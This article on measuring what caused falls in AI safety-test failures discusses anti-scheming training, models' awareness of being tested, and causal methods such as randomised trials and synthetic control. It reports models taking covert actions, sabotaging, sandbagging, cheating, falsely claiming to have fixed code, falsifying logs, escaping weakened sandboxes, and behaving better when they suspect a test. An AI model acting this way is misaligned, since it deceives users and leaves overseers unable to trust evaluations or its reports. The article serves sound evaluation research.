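The 26 held-out evaluations had more than 180 environments and covered behaviour such as sabotage, cheating and deliberate underperformance. Different researchers had built them independently of the training scenarios. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers read the reasoning behind every flagged run and counted only clear cases of intended deception. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double all the rates, leaving the thirtyfold reduction unchanged.

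The improvement was smaller in conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, where a model might, for example, falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a 55% reduction, compared with 97% for o3's covert actions. OpenAI suggests that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, may be one reason for the difference. But the two measures used different methods, and everyday deception may also have less in common with the training scenarios.

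### Editing the model's reasoning

The researchers counted a model as aware only if its written reasoning clearly stated that the task was a test of its alignment or honesty. A remark that the situation might be a simulation did not count. By this measure, o3 was aware in roughly 2% of runs before the training and 5% afterwards.

The researchers edited the model's reasoning to test whether awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Comparing aware runs with unaware ones would not show such an effect, because the most obvious tests might also be the least likely to prompt covert actions. Covert actions rose from 13% to 24% when the researchers removed statements about being in a test and let the model continue, and fell from 24% to 18% when they inserted such statements into reasoning that had none.

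These experiments are good evidence that awareness reduces covert actions, but the size of the effect is uncertain. An inserted statement may influence a model less than a conclusion the model reached itself, which could explain why the second change was smaller. In the first experiment, the researchers drew new samples of the reasoning until one contained no trace of awareness, and the samples they kept may have differed in other ways too.

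The figures allow a rough estimate of how much stated awareness contributed to o3's improvement. The training added about 3 aware runs per 100. If awareness makes a covert action 11 percentage points less likely, those runs account for about 0.3 points of the 12.6-point fall. Even if all 3 would otherwise have contained a covert action, they would account for only 3 points. Hobbhahn also thinks awareness very probably cannot explain the whole improvement.

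However, this estimate leaves out any awareness the model did not put into words. In March 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up on what it calls metagaming, a broader category that includes any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model's work. In one scenario that tempts a model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of o3's capabilities training and its release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing such thoughts down.

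After the anti-scheming training, the models usually gave the principles as their reason for acting openly. This is weak evidence that the principles caused the behaviour, because the researchers had selected training examples that contained this reasoning. Sometimes a model cited the right principle and lied anyway, and in rare cases a model invented one that required lying.

### Awareness as a mediator and as a background trend

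Safety training can lower the rate of covert actions in tests by two routes, and capabilities training can lower it by a third:

anti-scheming training → more honest behaviour → fewer covert actions

anti-scheming training → more awareness → fewer covert actions

capabilities training → more awareness → fewer covert actions

Awareness that the anti-scheming training produces is a mediator, whereas awareness that would have risen anyway is part of the background trend.

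During part of o3's capabilities training, before any safety training, the share of alignment-test runs with stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Yet in many of these tests, misaligned actions stayed about as common or became more common. This is compatible with the editing experiments. If awareness makes a covert action 11 percentage points less likely, an extra 18.6 aware runs per 100 would lower the overall rate by only about 2 points, which other changes could easily hide.

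Models' awareness of being tested can also rise after safety training. The researchers gave one of their trained models extensive further training in coding, and its rate of covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%, compared with 8.9% before the anti-scheming training. This suggests that most of the improvement lasted, but the coding training may also have increased awareness, which would have helped keep the rate low.

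A new model has usually had more capabilities training and more safety training than the old model it is compared with. Awareness of being tested that comes from the capabilities training then makes the safety training look more effective than it was, so evaluators should correct for this awareness. The Apollo and OpenAI study mostly avoids this problem because it compares the same models before and after the anti-scheming training. Some of the rise in awareness might still have come from extra training of any kind. Giving another copy of each model the same amount of unrelated training would show how much.

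### Splitting a fall in failures

Suppose a developer tests three versions of a model in 1,000 runs each, then repeats the runs with a perfect method of keeping awareness low. The numbers of covert actions are:

| Version | Ordinary test | Awareness kept low |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 200 | 220 |
| After capabilities training | 170 | 220 |
| After capabilities and anti-scheming training | 40 | 120 |

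In the ordinary test, covert actions fall by 160, from 200 to 40. Capabilities training alone would have reduced them to 170, so 30 of the 160 come from the background trend and the anti-scheming training caused the other 130. When awareness is low, the anti-scheming training reduces covert actions by 100, from 220 to 120. So 100 of the 130 occur even when awareness is low, and the other 30 depend on the extra awareness that the anti-scheming training produced.

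The anti-scheming training lowered the test result by 130, including 30 that came from making the model better at recognising tests. An analyst who treated all awareness as a confounder would subtract its whole effect and wrongly conclude that the training lowered the result by 100. However, 100 is the better figure for someone deciding whether to release the model, who needs to know how much the training will improve behaviour when the model does not suspect a test.

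Keeping awareness low in only the final version would give another wrong answer, because awareness had lowered the original model's score too. The original model had 220 covert actions with awareness low, but this comparison would use its ordinary score of 200. Comparing 200 with 120 would suggest that only 80 of the 160 remain.

Leaving out every run in which the model mentions a test can create the appearance of improvement where there is none. Suppose 50 scenarios are crude and 50 are realistic. A model that recognises none of them as tests takes covert actions in 20 of the crude ones and 5 of the realistic ones, or 25% overall. Training then teaches it only to recognise the crude scenarios and behave well in them. It still takes covert actions in 5 of the 50 realistic ones, or 10%. An evaluator who counted only unaware runs would see a fall from 25% to 10%, although the model behaves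 as before whenever it is unaware.

### Suppressing internal signs of awareness

Anthropic has tried to reduce several of its models' awareness of being tested and reported the results in their system cards. Its researchers look for patterns of activity that appear inside a model when it recognizes a test, weaken them while the model runs, and check whether it misbehaves more. In principle, this can also reduce awareness that the model doesn't express.

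The first of these models was Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the strictest measure, it said it was being tested in 54% of Apollo's test runs. Fortune (2025) quotes Apollo's warning that the model's low deception rates might be "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that suppressing this awareness made such statements much less common and in some cases increased misaligned behaviour. The blog post *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, by thezvi, argues that awareness was not the main reason for the model's better results, because it also improved in situations it could not have distinguished from real use.

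Anthropic repeated the test on later models. With Claude Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had little effect on other evaluations. hugobowne's summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes the same pattern, with limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

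This comparison put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage, because the older models' scores still included any benefit from awareness. The result therefore suggests a real improvement if the suppression worked. It may not have, because weakening these signals can make a model mention tests less without making it much less aware of them. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that, by some measures, suppression had little effect on that model's unstated awareness.

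Suppressing a model's recognition of tests may also impair its recognition of suspicious requests, because the signals involved may overlap. Anthropic raised this possibility for Opus 4.6, suggesting that the model may detect misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, and that it might do the same in real use. If so, some of the increase in misbehaviour came from damaging a useful safeguard, and the suppression test overstates how much the original score depended on awareness. This would fit the results, since cooperation with misuse rose while deception hardly changed.

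An evaluator could check for such side effects by weakening unrelated signals to the same degree. If misbehaviour rose just as much, the disturbance itself would be the likely cause. The evaluator could also try the suppression on requests from real misuse that contain no signs of a test. If suppression makes the model more cooperative with those too, it is probably weakening the model's ability to recognise misuse.

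Awareness of being tested has continued to rise in newer models. Anthropic found that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Both voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

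The same article reports a large improvement in a test with a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. Some of that drop may have come from greater awareness of being tested.

According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewing system judged that awareness of being tested had affected something the model did in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that these figures don't show whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

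A simpler experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives some idea of the effect. It used an environment that tempts models to cheat, and added a line to the prompt saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

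Without the line telling the models about the test, the newer model cheated 23 points less often than the older one. Adding the line doubled the apparent improvement to 46 points. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test even without the line, so the improvement in real use could be smaller than 23 points. The result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work, and its author calls it very tentative.

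### Awareness that lowers a score

Models that notice they are being tested can still look less safe than they do in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that tested whether six models respected warnings. The researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared the results with similar cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, the models wrote that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

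The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the difference. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred what the test measured, but in only 22.8% of attempts where they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in the material. In those attempts, they may have mistaken the warning itself for a planted instruction.

The gap between 61.3% and 22.8% may overstate the effect of the guess, because the researchers observed the guesses rather than assigning them. A clearly worded warning could make a model more likely both to guess correctly and to comply. The matching between test and real cases was also approximate. Even so, keeping awareness low might well raise the models' scores in this test, although it lowered them in the tests of covert actions.

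## How to test a claim that one intervention explains the result

Suppose a developer reports that its old model failed 23% of safety test runs and its new model failed 4%, and says that a new kind of safety training caused the whole 19-point fall. An evaluator can test the claim in six steps: state the effect and its counterfactual, list the rival causes, re-score both models the same way, choose a design that separates the effect of the training from those of the rival causes, run checks that should fail if the claim is wrong, and report whatever is left as unexplained. The order matters because an evaluator who picks a design before listing the rival causes may pick one that can't rule out the most likely of them.

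### Stating the effect and its counterfactual

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a template for wording a causal claim, with blanks for the people and tasks studied, the intervention, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the outcome, the counterfactual, the period, and the limits beyond which the claim needs more evidence. A claim that cannot be put into this form usually goes beyond its evidence.

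The developer's claim has no counterfactual. Comparing the new model's 4% with the old model's rate measures the combined effect of everything that changed between them. To isolate the training's effect, the evaluator needs the rate the new model would have had without that training.

The same choice arises in studies of people. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who study how access to AI changes human performance. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The measured benefit of Copilot therefore depends on which older tools the comparison group keeps.

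Before seeing the results, the evaluator should choose one main outcome and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Someone who chooses them afterward can nearly always find an outcome that improved.

### Listing the rival causes

*Causal Software Engineering* (Pietrantuono, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from computer operations. A team changes how its program retries failed requests, and within an hour the slowest responses become faster. The monitoring software attributes the improvement to the new release. But in the same hour, another service had added capacity and some traffic had moved away from a busy region. When the team later repeats the change without the extra capacity, response times get worse and an incident follows.

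One recommended method is to keep an intervention log, in which engineers record what they changed, when and where, what they expected to happen, and what else changed at the time. A log written on the day is likely to be more complete than a list compiled later to explain a success.

The parts of a residual give the evaluator a checklist:

| Part of the residual | What to look for in the developer's case |
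|---|---|
| Background trend | Did failures also fall between earlier models that lacked this training? |
| Regression to the mean | Did the developer start the training because of one unusually bad result? |
| Change in measurement | Did the prompts, length limits or scoring program change? Does the new model recognise tests more often? |
| Other causes | Did the new model also have more parameters, better data or other new training? |
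| Interactions | Would the training have worked as well on the old model? |
| Chance | How many runs were there, and how many really different scenarios? |

### Re-scoring the old and new systems with one test

The evaluator should next run both models on the same questions, with the same prompts, scaffold, length limits and scoring program. Suppose the old model's rate is then 20% instead of the published 23%, because the old scoring program had counted some harmless answers as failures. Three of the 19 points came from the change in scoring, and the other 16 remain to be explained.

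If the old model is no longer available but its answers are, the evaluator can re-score them with the new scoring program. This removes the effect of the change in scoring, but not the effect of any change in prompts. If the answers are gone too, the evaluator can only estimate how much the change in measurement might have contributed.

If people grade the answers, the guidelines recommend removing labels that identify the system and shuffling the answers. Otherwise, graders who expect the new model to be safer may score it more leniently.

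Even on a fixed test, a newer model may score higher because it has seen the questions or is better at recognising when it is being tested. The evaluator therefore also needs a held-out evaluation and some measure of how well each model recognises tests.

### Choosing a design

| Design | When it applies | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | The evaluator can let chance decide who gets the intervention | The control group does without it, the groups do not influence each other, and dropouts do not differ between them |
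| Stepped introduction | Everyone will get the intervention, but at different times | Those still waiting do not start early, and their place in the queue is unrelated to how they would have changed |
| Factorial experiment | Several changes can be switched on and off separately | Switching one change off leaves the others as they were |
| Ablation | One component can be removed from a working system | The conclusion applies only with the other components in place |
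| Replayed runs | An agent can be returned to an earlier state | The restored state matches the original |
| Difference-in-differences | A similar untreated group has measurements from before and after | Both groups would have changed by the same amount |
| Synthetic control | One or a few units got the intervention, and many others with long records did not | A mix of untreated units that matched before would have gone on matching |
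| Interrupted time series | The intervention began on a known date, and there is a long record on both sides of it | The earlier trend would have continued, and nothing else changed on that date |
| Empirical Bayes correction | Officials chose the units for their bad records | The comparison sites really are similar, and the trend is handled separately |

Many evaluators choose controls by surface features. Portela and colleagues give the example of hospitals matched on size and teaching status, and recommend also matching on the initial quality of care and on the factors through which the intervention is supposed to work. When an organisation would refuse to be left out, they favour introducing the intervention to organisations in stages, although these trials last longer and are harder to analyse.

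### Randomised trials of AI systems

In AI research, most randomised trials measure how much a tool helps people with tasks such as writing software or planning a biology experiment. Researchers call these human uplift studies. Paskov and colleagues' interviews covered 16 such studies, 15 of them randomised.

Unlike a drug, an AI model can change during a trial, and the company may not tell the researchers. One interviewee noticed that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants have the old version while others have the new one, they are not all receiving the same intervention. Researchers can ask the company to keep one version available until the trial ends.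 If that isn't possible, they can send the model the same set of questions every week to detect changes.

Keeping control groups from using AI is also hard. Suppose a tool raises the share of people who finish a task from 40% to 60%, and 30% of the control group secretly use it. The control group's rate becomes 46%, and the trial shows a gain of 14 points instead of 20. Dividing 14 by 0.7, the difference in usage rates between the groups, recovers the 20-point gain. This works only if group assignment affects people's results solely through their use of the tool.

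Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest lending the control group restricted laptops, or offering an amnesty after the study so that people can admit to using AI. Some would then remove those people from the data, but this is risky because people who cheat may be the ones who found the task hardest, so removing them could leave an unusually able control group. The guidelines recommend that the main analysis keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to. Where colleagues share what they learn from the tool, researchers can randomise whole teams, and many small teams are usually better than a few large ones.

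METR (2026) describes a problem that randomisation could not solve. METR's first trial, using data from early 2025, found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Its second trial began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also been in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more), while the 47 newcomers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

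Better AI tools may not explain the whole change from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR thinks the tools probably did improve, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Randomisation made the comparison fair for the tasks that programmers submitted, but the missing tasks were probably those where AI would have saved the most time. METR therefore believes the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimate.

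METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which it sets the tasks. It could also assign each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop people from choosing tasks selectively but would probably make more of them refuse to take part. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post, proposes comparing people who use the current generation of models with people who use the next. This avoids the need for a control group without AI, but it measures only what the newer model adds. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggests using the staggered releases that companies often make anyway. Users still waiting for the product can serve as concurrent controls if practical limits, rather than users' characteristics, determine who gets it first.

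Researchers disagree about how much statistical evidence such trials should aim for. The guidelines recommend a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, stricter than the usual 0.05. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for these studies, which should instead describe how AI changes what people do.

Meeting the strict threshold requires a large sample. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 at that threshold, a simple two-group trial needs about 330 people, whereas the median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110. Detailed description is therefore often the most useful result of a small study, since it may show how a tool helps or where people get stuck. But it cannot establish how large the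 tool's effect was, which requires a comparison with enough people.

### Interrupted time series

When an intervention reaches everyone on the same day, there may be no control group at all. The evaluator can then use the outcome's own history, fitting one line to the measurements before the intervention and another to those after it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method, and Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020) later corrected its equation:

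Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Yₜ is the outcome at time T, and T₀ is when the intervention began. Xₜ is 0 before the intervention and 1 afterwards. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the trend before the intervention. β₂ is the immediate change in level, and β₃ is the change in trend.

Suppose a company counts harmful replies per million conversations with its chatbot. The count starts at 100 and falls by 1 a month. In month 24 the company adds a filter, which cuts the count by 6 at once and by a further 0.5 each month after that. So β₀ is 100, β₁ is −1, β₂ is −6 and β₃ is −0.5. In month 36 the count is 52. Without the filter it would have been 64, so the filter lowered it by 12. Someone who only compared month 36 with month 23, when the count was 77, would have credited the filter with the whole drop of 25.

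If an analyst uses T in place of (T − T₀), the line fits the data equally well, but β₂ becomes +6. β₂ then measures the gap between the two lines at month 0, long before the filter existed, so someone who reads it as the immediate effect would think the filter had made things worse.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues stress that analysts should decide in advance whether they expect a change in level, slope or both, a step that many leave out. An analyst who tries every shape will probably find one that fits. Measurements from neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so 36 monthly measurements contain less information than 36 independent ones. *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies*, which applies the method to ambulance care, explains that the analysis usually has to adjust for this. Otherwise, the confidence intervals are usually too narrow.

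Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call interrupted time series analysis arguably the "next best" method when a randomised trial is impossible. It accounts well for a steady background trend. But if a company adds a filter to its chatbot, the method cannot separate the filter's effect from that of anything else that began in the same month, such as a new version of the chatbot. Data over the same period from a similar product without the filter would help, if the company has any.

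### Synthetic control

When one unit gets an intervention and no single untreated unit closely resembles it, an analyst can use synthetic control, which compares the treated unit with a weighted average of several untreated ones. The analyst chooses weights that are zero or more and add up to 1, so that the average follows the treated unit as closely as possible before the intervention. The estimated effect is the gap between them afterwards.

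In this example, the numbers are monthly machine failures at three sites, one of which starts a safety programme after the third month:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | After the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated site | 50 | 52 | 48 | 34 |
| Site A | 40 | 44 | 36 | 32 |
| Site B | 80 | 76 | 84 | 64 |
| 0.75 × A + 0.25 × B | 50 | 52 | 48 | 40 |

The mix matches the treated site exactly in the first three months and then falls to 40, so the programme prevented an estimated 6 failures a month. Comparing the treated site only with its own past would give an estimate of 16. Difference-in-differences with the plain average of A and B would give 4, because Site B is much larger than the treated site and its count fell by more.

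Three months of data are far too few in practice. With a short record, the weights may fit random fluctuations that will not recur, which brings regression to the mean back into the estimate. The treated unit also has to lie within the range of the others, since no weighted average of A and B could match a site with 100 failures a month.

To judge whether a gap of 6 is unusual, the analyst pretends that each untreated site in turn had the programme and calculates its gap in the same way. Among 20 sites, the treated site would have the largest gap by chance about one time in 20. With three sites, this would happen a third of the time, so the example above is very weak evidence.

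### Checks that could prove the claim wrong

Each design depends on assumptions that the evaluator cannot fully verify. A negative control is an outcome that the intervention cannot affect but that the suspected confounders can. If that outcome also changes, something other than the intervention probably contributed to the result. The evaluation of Matching Michigan used the infections that English patients already had on arrival in intensive care as a negative control.

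Suppose the developer's training was meant to reduce deception, and the test also records arithmetic mistakes. Deception fell by 16 points between the old model and the new one, and arithmetic mistakes fell by 5. Training against deception should not improve arithmetic, so the drop in arithmetic mistakes suggests that the new model is better in general.

Rohde and Hazlett (2024), in *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes*, show how to use such a result to correct the estimate:

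corrected effect = observed change − m × (change in the negative control − the intervention's own effect on it)

Here m is how strongly the hidden causes affect the main outcome compared with the negative control. The evaluator cannot estimate m from the data, so they have to argue for a plausible range. If the training had no effect on arithmetic, the corrected effect on deception is 11 points when m is 1, 6 points when m is 2, and zero only when m is 3.2. Anyone who says the training had no effect on deception therefore has to explain why general improvement would reduce deception more than three times as much as it reduced arithmetic mistakes.

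Difference-in-differences is the special case of this formula where m is 1, meaning that the original gap would have stayed the same without the intervention. The American HIV clinics that joined a programme were 3 points behind the controls beforehand, a gap that the programme cannot have caused, and 2 points ahead afterwards. If m is 1, the estimated effect is 2 − (−3), or 5 points. If the clinics' original disadvantage would have shrunk by half anyway, m is 0.5 and the estimate is 2 − 0.5 × (−3), or 3.5 points.

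Rohde and Hazlett tried their approach on a job training programme whose effect was already known from an experiment. Assumptions they considered reasonable gave a range that included the experimental result. That is encouraging, although knowing the right answer makes it easier to judge assumptions reasonable.

An unchanged negative control does not rule out hidden causes, because they may affect only the main outcome. For example, a new model that is better at recognising tests might deceive less in them but be no better at arithmetic, the negative control.

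Evaluators can also use a placebo date. They take only the data from before the intervention, pretend that it began earlier, and repeat the analysis. For the chatbot, an analyst could pretend that the filter arrived in month 12. If the equation then showed a drop of about 6, the filter could not have caused it. The drop might appear because the count had never fallen in a straight line. Evaluators can use a placebo intervention in a similar way, such as the unrelated training suggested for the anti-scheming study.

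### How large a hidden trend would have to be

An evaluator who cannot measure the background trend can still calculate how large it would have to be to explain the result. If the developer's two models came out eight months apart, a background improvement of 2 points a month would account for the whole 16-point fall. With 1,000 independent runs of each model, the 95% confidence interval for the fall is about 13 to 19 points. A cautious evaluator would use the lower bound of 13 points, which a trend of about 1.6 points a month would explain.

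To interpret these figures, the evaluator needs to know how quickly the developer's earlier models improved without the new training. Suppose they improved by between 0.5 and 1.25 points a month. Over eight months that would be 4 to 10 points, which leaves 6 to 12 of the 16 points for the training. If earlier models had sometimes improved by 2 points a month, the evaluator could not rule out that the training did nothing. The calculation assumes that the new model would have improved at a similar rate without the training, which may not be true if the developer made other unusually large changes to it.

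### Dividing credit between two changes

The most direct way to separate the training from the other changes is a factorial experiment, which tests every combination. Suppose the developer builds all four versions and finds these failure rates:

| | Without the new training | With the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 12% |
| New model | 10% | 4% |

The full fall is 16 points. If the developer adds the training first, the training removes 8 points and the new model then removes another 8. If the new model comes first, it removes 10 points and the training removes 6. Both descriptions are correct, so the credit each change gets depends on the order in which they are added. Alone, the training removes 8 points and the new model removes 10. These add up to 18, which is 2 more than the full fall because their effects overlap.

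The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, averages each cause's contribution over every possible order:

training = (8 + 6) / 2 = 7

new model = (10 + 8) / 2 = 9

The method is attractive because the shares, 7 and 9, add up to 16 and treat the two causes alike. But no two of the four versions have failure rates that differ by 7 or 9. The experiment measured the four failure rates, and the analyst chose the rule of averaging over orders.

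The shares also depend on how the analyst counts the causes. Suppose the new model differs from the old one in size and data, and neither change helps without the other. If the analyst lists size and data separately, there are three causes and six possible orders. The training removes 6 points in the two orders where it comes last and 8 points in the other four. Its share rises from 7 points to about 7.3, although none of the failure rates has changed.

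Even the overlap depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in relative terms. The training reduces the new model's failure rate by less than the old model's in percentage points (6 against 8), but by more in relative terms (60% against 40%).

Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, argues that when two causes jointly produce part of an effect, each should be credited with the effect it has alone plus some share of the joint effect, and that any share is defensible. He proposes reporting the whole range for each cause, which here is 6 to 8 points for the training and 8 to 10 for the new model. The range shrinks to a single number when the causes do not interact. When they do, collecting more data does not eliminate the range, because it reflects a disagreement about definitions.

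Weitze points out that people making a decision can often avoid dividing the credit. A developer deciding whether to keep the training for its new model needs to know that dropping it would raise failures from 4% to 10%. A developer that still sells the old model needs to know that the training lowers that model's failures from 20% to 12%. Neither needs the Shapley share of 7 percentage points, which is the average of the two effects.

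According to the guidelines, estimating an interaction takes roughly four times as many participants as estimating a single effect. With 1,000 independent runs of each version, the training's 6-point effect on the new model has a margin of error of about 2 points. The 2-point overlap has a margin of about 4 points, so the true overlap could easily be zero. Each additional change also doubles the number of versions, so ten changes would need 1,024.

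### When only two of the four versions exist

Developers usually have only the old model without the new training and the new model with it. The 16-point drop, from 20% to 4%, is the combined effect of the new model and the new training. If neither change does harm, the training could account for anywhere from zero to all 16 points.

Training one more version, the new model without the new safety training, would give the 10% and therefore the safety training's effect on the model that people will use. The evaluator still could not calculate the interaction or the Shapley shares without knowing the safety training's effect on the old model, but the developer may not need them.

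If retraining a large model costs too much, the developer can build all four versions of a small one. The evaluator then has to say that each cause's share of the result was measured in the small model and may differ in the large one. Anthropic's blackmail experiments are evidence of this kind, since they mostly used models smaller than Opus 4. If that is impossible too, the evaluator can use the trend in earlier models to set limits, such as the 6 to 12 points above.

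### Reporting the remainder

If the developer does build the new model without the training, the evaluator can replace the original claim of 19 points with this account:

| Part of the fall | Points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Change in scoring | 3 | Both models re-scored with the same program |
| New training, applied to the new model | 6 | The new model with and without it |
| Other differences between the models | 10 | Not separated |

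The last row, which is the largest part of the fall, is still a residual. It may include better data, a larger model, more awareness of being tested and causes that nobody has thought of. The developer could investigate any of these, but until it does, the evaluator should not attribute the 10 points to any specific cause. Pietrantuono and colleagues likewise prefer a method that sometimes reports that the data cannot support a claim over one that always gives a confident answer.
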